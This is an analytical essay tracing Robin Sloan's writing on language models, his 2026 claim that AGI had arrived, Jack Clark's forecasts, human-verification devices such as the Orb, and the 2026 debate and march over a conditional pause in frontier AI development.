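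Software that communicates through a language model also depends on which model it uses. When Google redirected software from one Gemini model to the next in October 2026, Sloan complained mainly on behalf of people who used models as he had recommended, as steps in a larger process. A program passes on an odd reply that someone chatting with the model could notice and question. Developers normally warn one another about a "breaking change", an update that stops existing software from working, but Sloan thought the idea barely applied to models. He imagined a program that relied on how the old model evaluated pictures of radishes.

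The Braggoscope largely avoids this problem, unlike software that calls a model every time someone uses it. Webb runs GPT while building the site and saves the results as ordinary web pages. A replacement model might file new episodes differently, but it can't change how the old ones are filed.

### "AGI is here"

Sloan had earlier asked readers to imagine a universal function, and in January 2026 announced that they had one. *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (Sloan, 2026) argues that companies had already built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people usually reserve for a future system that matches humans across most kinds of work. Sloan emphasizes the word "general". Earlier landmarks such as AlphaGo, which played the board game Go, did one job each. Language models were trained only to predict text, but turned out to be able to do a vast range of things.

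Sloan dates the arrival to 2020 and OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It showed that GPT-3 could take on a new task from instructions and a few examples in the prompt, without further training. Sloan says GPT-3 outperformed specialised models on a wide range of tasks. In OpenAI's results, it beat them on some tests but fell well short on others. His argument can still hold, because the range of tasks GPT-3 could attempt was new.

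He also had a tactical reason for announcing that AGI had arrived. As long as AGI is about to arrive, he argued, AI companies can keep asking for more money and electricity to reach it. If critics declare that it is already here, they can look at the technology people actually have and ask "what now?" He didn't think critics needed the companies' permission to do this. At Twitter, he had seen that the staff used the service constantly but still didn't understand much of what other people did with it, and he thought AI companies were in the same position.

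Sloan admitted that the models had severe limits. They had no access to most of the physical world, and they struggled with some unfamiliar puzzles that a person could solve in minutes. He distinguished their "immediate" generality from the "eventual" generality of a diligent human, who may start slowly but succeeds in the end. He then proposed a rule that anyone who finds themselves distinguishing kinds of generality is looking at AGI. The rule is funny, but under it every careful objection counts as evidence for his view.

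The date shows how low his threshold is. GPT-3 could not reliably add five-digit numbers, and in 2023 Webb had to repair its JSON. A person can accept that such a system was general and still know very little about which jobs to trust it with. Definitions of AGI that refer to valuable work are vaguer, as Sloan complains, but they are at least meant to address that.

Several of Sloan's friends could accept "general" but objected to "intelligence". In *February thoughts*, Sloan (2026) called this reasonable and replied that "intelligence" was simply part of the name, best read as "doing what these things do". That reading settles the matter by leaving out most of what people argue about with AGI. In *June thoughts*, Sloan (2026) gave a better reason for calling the models general. AI companies sell the same model for financial analysis, military targeting and relationship advice, and when they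 improve it, it improves for everyone.

### Who took the essay up

The direct response to "Phase change" was small. Simon Willison, one of the critics Sloan had named, posted the universal-function question on his blog the day the essay came out. He added no comment, so the post shows only that he found the question worth passing on. The blog's page for that day, *Friday, 10th March 2023* (2023), also has a long post in which Willison explains that ChatGPT can't open web links, even though it convincingly appears to.

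Spencer Chang, an artist and programmer, tried to build on the essay in a proposal to Summer of Protocols, a research programme. *Plaintext Transfer Protocol (PTTP) towards a universal natural language api protocol* quotes Sloan's "totally sci-fi vision of computers just TALKING to each other". Chang had noticed that people invent small protocols all the time, such as writing "TODO" before a task or "@" before a name. These habits usually stay inside the app where they began. He wanted to use language models to carry them between apps, so that a line about the sunrise in one person's private journal could also appear in a shared collection of sunrises.

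Chang planned to study these habits, draft a specification and build a prototype that would convert data between two incompatible systems. The proposal is evidence that Sloan's closing suggestion led at least one person to plan a project, but it doesn't show whether the project worked.

Nobody appears to have published a sustained rebuttal of the essay. Webb's original announcement of the Braggoscope, a month before the essay, had a much larger audience, but those readers were responding to Webb. The announcement received 688 points on the technology forum Hacker News, and *32 posts tagged gpt-3*, an index on his blog, marks it as one of his five most popular posts of 2023.

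The readers who did take up "Phase change" already knew Sloan's work. In 2009, Willison had recommended the short story that became *Mr. Penumbra's 24-Hour Bookstore* (*5 posts tagged "robin-sloan"*), and Chang's proposal also cites Sloan's Spring '83.

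## What it means to "brace" for AI

Sloan took the advice to brace from Jack Clark, so its value depends partly on how far readers can trust Clark. Sloan acknowledged that Clark, who by then worked at Anthropic, was no longer disinterested, but did not mention that Clark co-founded the company, as Clark says in his newsletter, *Import AI*.

In June 2026 Clark and Marina Favaro published some of Anthropic's internal records, which only insiders could otherwise see, in the company's *When AI builds itself*. By May, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code that went into its products and systems, up from a few per cent in early 2025. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that the newest model let them produce about four times as much. The company thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

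Outsiders can't check figures like these, and Clark gains if people believe them. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the piece appeared as Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark had estimated in May a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. That forecast might encourage investors to buy shares, even if it alarms a novelist.

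In Clark's favour, he also publishes evidence against his forecast. In *Import AI 467*, he described a test in which researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The papers' human authors graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission, and rejected both attempts because they contained nothing new. Clark wrote that this kind of weakness could delay the automation of AI research.

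Readers have good reason to trust Clark's summaries of research, which they can check against the sources, but less reason to trust his dates. Sloan trusted Clark's character and has a personal connection to him. In September 2026, he posted about a live event the two were doing together in San Francisco (Sloan, 2026).

### Saliva at the login screen

Clark puts a very short story in each newsletter. The one that stayed with Sloan, "Reality Authentication", dates from December 2022 and is set in 2034. To log in, the narrator spits into a cup and plugs the cup into a device, which confirms the user is human. The narrator then plays in an all-human gaming league called the No-Centaurs (in chess, a centaur is a person playing together with a computer), talks to a therapist who is working without an AI assistant, and sends some email. Afterwards the narrator goes back to the regular internet,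 which is faster but full of programs called Attention Harvesters and safe to browse only with paid protection.

Sloan thought that bracing for AI might mean imagining human-only spaces, online and off. He thought a golden age of "get that robot out of my face" might be coming. He also thought language models could wreck the internet even if AI did not wreck the world. People might then look back on a "Web Parenthesis, 1990-2030", a weird and enjoyable period whose appeal later generations would not quite understand.

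Tools for Humanity, a start-up founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now makes something close to Clark's cup, though it uses eyes instead of saliva. The device, called the Orb, is a camera about the size of a football. *How Humans Take Back the Internet From AI Bots* (Bateman and Pickles, 2026) discusses how it works. Nick Pickles is the company's chief policy officer, so he has an interest in promoting the Orb.

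The Orb's sensors check, partly by measuring heat, that the face in front of them is live and not a picture on a tablet. The system then uses the iris pattern to check that the person has not enrolled before. The images stay encrypted on the person's phone, and a dating app that requires proof receives only confirmation that the user is a unique human. If the app bans someone, it can recognise the same ID when that person tries to open another account. The company decided against fingerprints because they produce duplicates in very large populations, and against voices and faces because AI can imitate them.

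By May 2026 the Orb had photographed about 17 million people, or roughly one person in 500. A human-only internet would need far more. The Orb also verifies only who owns an account, not who wrote the posts. Jon Bateman, the interviewer, suspected that some of the professors he followed for news of the war in Iran were using AI to write their posts. A league called the No-Centaurs would want to exclude this combination of human and AI, which a saliva test wouldn't detect either.

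Pickles expects people to use such IDs to authorise AI agents as well. A hair salon could then check that a real customer had sent the agent asking for an appointment. The ID would let machines in, which is almost the reverse of its purpose in Clark's story.

### Is the web closing?

Some websites have already had trouble with the volume of machine activity. Pickles cites Digg, a discussion site whose managers said they closed it because bots overwhelmed their defences. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, received about one billion saved changes in 2025. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year, and was struggling to add capacity.

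Bots on Digg drove out the conversation people came for, whereas much of GitHub's extra traffic is presumably work that people asked their agents to do. AI also sends human visitors to websites, as Sloan's olive oil company and Val Town found. Sites that depend on advertising are more exposed, because advertisers pay for human attention and may stop if they cannot tell people from bots.

The nearest thing so far to an Attention Harvester is a prototype computer worm that Clark described in the summer of 2026. Researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere built it around an open-weight language model, which anyone can download and run. The worm runs the model on the computers it infects to plan its next attack. It found a weakness about 80 per cent of the time, exploited what it found about 53 per cent of the time, and then copied itself 88 per cent of the time. Multiplying these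 rates gives a success rate of about 37 per cent for a full attack. Clark suggested that people might need to release their own defensive agents, roughly like those his narrator had paid for.

By late 2026 the web was more crowded and less trustworthy, but it had not closed. Sloan's end date of 2030 still looks more like a provocation than a forecast.

### From a private question to a public demand

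Sloan's other advice from 2023 is to form a question of one's own. A person can do this alone in an evening, but the advice includes nothing for companies or governments to do. Someone who asks what she wants from the internet, and decides it is a forum full of people, can join one and then lose it because its owners cannot keep the bots out. Her question also doesn't affect how quickly AI companies build the next model.

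On 4 June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of the most advanced AI. Sloan (2026) called this "extremely welcome news" the same day in *The architecture of a pause*. He thought it self-evident that a slowdown or pause would be wise, though he understood that arranging one would be complicated.

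On 11 July, Sloan joined a march in San Francisco organised by the group Stop the AI Race. His *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) describes a crowd in the low hundreds walking from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's headquarters with a marching band. The marchers wanted the head of every major AI laboratory to commit publicly to pausing work on the most capable models if every other major laboratory in the world credibly does the same. Sloan wrote that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, but this one attracted him because its demand was clear and the companies could conceivably meet it.

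Some of them had already said things that came close. According to the organisers' event page (Stop The AI Race, 2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would be open to a conditional pause, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race. But the organisers complained that in February Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise to pause if its own AI became too dangerous. A new promise would achieve little if a company could drop it as easily.

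Sloan's argument for a pause has four points, and he believes that nobody in the debate disputes them:

1. AI is a powerful technology.
2. It operates in a way that no one really understands.
3. It has profound effects on the economy and on human psychology.
4. Those effects are very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to plan around.

He concludes that AI calls for great caution, with countries deliberating over years instead of companies publishing safety documents every few weeks. The point about companies repeats the slightly overstated claim from "Phase change".

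A person could accept all four points and still oppose a pause. Willison quotes Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who wants to open up AI's self-improvement to as many people as possible because he fears an imbalance of power. If the main danger is that a few companies get far ahead, a pause that leaves them in front might not help. Sloan's four points show that the situation is risky, but he also needs to argue that a pause would reduce the risk more than the alternatives would.

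Sloan also offers a reason for a pause that doesn't depend on the worst predictions. It would prove that people can make choices about a powerful technology. If they can't, he writes, then a machine god already rules the planet, "and it's called the market".

Sloan did not want to outlaw language models. He repeated a point he credits to Clark, that businesses and researchers could spend decades absorbing the models that already exist. He was also praising Claude Fable's work on his code that same month, which fits this position.

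### Reece's objection

Manton Reece, a software developer who likes Sloan's books and blog, read the report of the march and disagreed. He thinks a pause cannot work because coordinating with Chinese laboratories and "all open source" seems nearly impossible. He would prefer better plans for renewable energy and a fund similar to a universal basic income to help people through the economic changes. He argues that society will need both however fast AI develops.

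The marchers' demand partly answers him because it is conditional. A chief executive who makes the promise does not have to stop until every other major laboratory credibly stops, and so loses nothing by promising if a Chinese laboratory refuses. If all the chief executives make the promise, each learns that the others are willing to stop, and they can start arguing about how to check compliance.

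Clark and Favaro address that problem in Anthropic's text, writing that several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify such agreements, but admit that these took decades to build and that AI leaves less time. A company can hide model training far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo. It also has an enormous incentive to cheat, because whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead.

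Technical progress may make training easier to hide. In *Import AI 480*, Clark reported in November that a start-up had trained a model on two groups of chips about 9,000 miles apart. The start-up used only 320 processors, far fewer than a frontier model needs. Still, inspectors could not safely assume that all the training would happen in one enormous building.

Anthropic's text does not discuss open-weight models, the other half of Reece's objection. An agreement could stop companies from training new ones, but nobody could recall copies already downloaded. The Toronto worm ran on a 2025 model that fits on a single processor, and no company could switch it off. The marchers could reply that they are asking for a halt to frontier development and never promised to deal with older models. That reply works for hobbyists but less well for China, where, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls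 slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026), the industry has consistently favoured publishing its models. A Chinese company that kept releasing stronger open-weight models would defeat both the pause and any attempt to contain its results.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that governments deal with this through a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, with verification because the parties do not trust each other. These limits would also cover open-weight models, since they restrict how developers make a model, whatever they do with it afterwards. The proposal also requires much more than a promise from a few chief executives.

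Even a verified pause would need an end. Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but the company does not answer these questions itself. An article from the National University of Singapore criticises Anthropic for this and asks what safety research would have to achieve before development could resume. The marchers' demand does not answer these questions either.

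The conditional promise also has a weakness, because a company can make it without slowing down. Anthropic argues that if one laboratory stopped alone, it would mainly change which laboratory was ahead. When employees and leaders of the big laboratories asked the US government in July to help develop ways of pacing AI, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied, "They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists his charge of bad faith among the main objections, along with China and the suspicion that large companies want rules that keep out smaller rivals.

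### Sloan's view in autumn 2026

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees had signed that request by the end of July. It called for tools that would make a slowdown possible, not the slowdown itself. In early September Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI went further. He wrote that no lab had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, which its admirers called a "generational leap", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

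In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) was struck that industry leaders now agreed on the need to slow down. He doubted that politicians would act on it, because the issue offers voters "absolutely no political red meat". He thought the issue's consequences were concrete, but that questions of alignment and control might as well be experimental poetry to most people. He thought the task would be difficult for the world's technocrats.

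Two months earlier, he had been more hopeful about the public. When the march passed a baseball stadium during a game, he guessed that most of the fans inside would side with the protesters over the AI companies. He may have been right both times, since people can agree with a cause without voting on it.

On 18 November, when Anthropic's share sale was in the news, Sloan wrote that the risks of AI systems improving themselves were "real and urgent". He also believed humanity would find a way through the next few years, though not elegantly. He compared Claude to the Apple II, an early product from a company that had barely begun, and said anyone who thought AI development was nearly complete was kidding themselves. He expected useful robots, for example, to take decades of refinement.

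Clark told his readers that month that the singularity had begun, meaning a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. Sloan had used almost the same description in July as a reason to slow down. In November he still hoped that progress would slow, but he wanted the slowdown to feel more like a field settling in for long work than an industry under furious restraint. He did not explain how that would happen while the companies were still racing, or why he expected people to come through safely.
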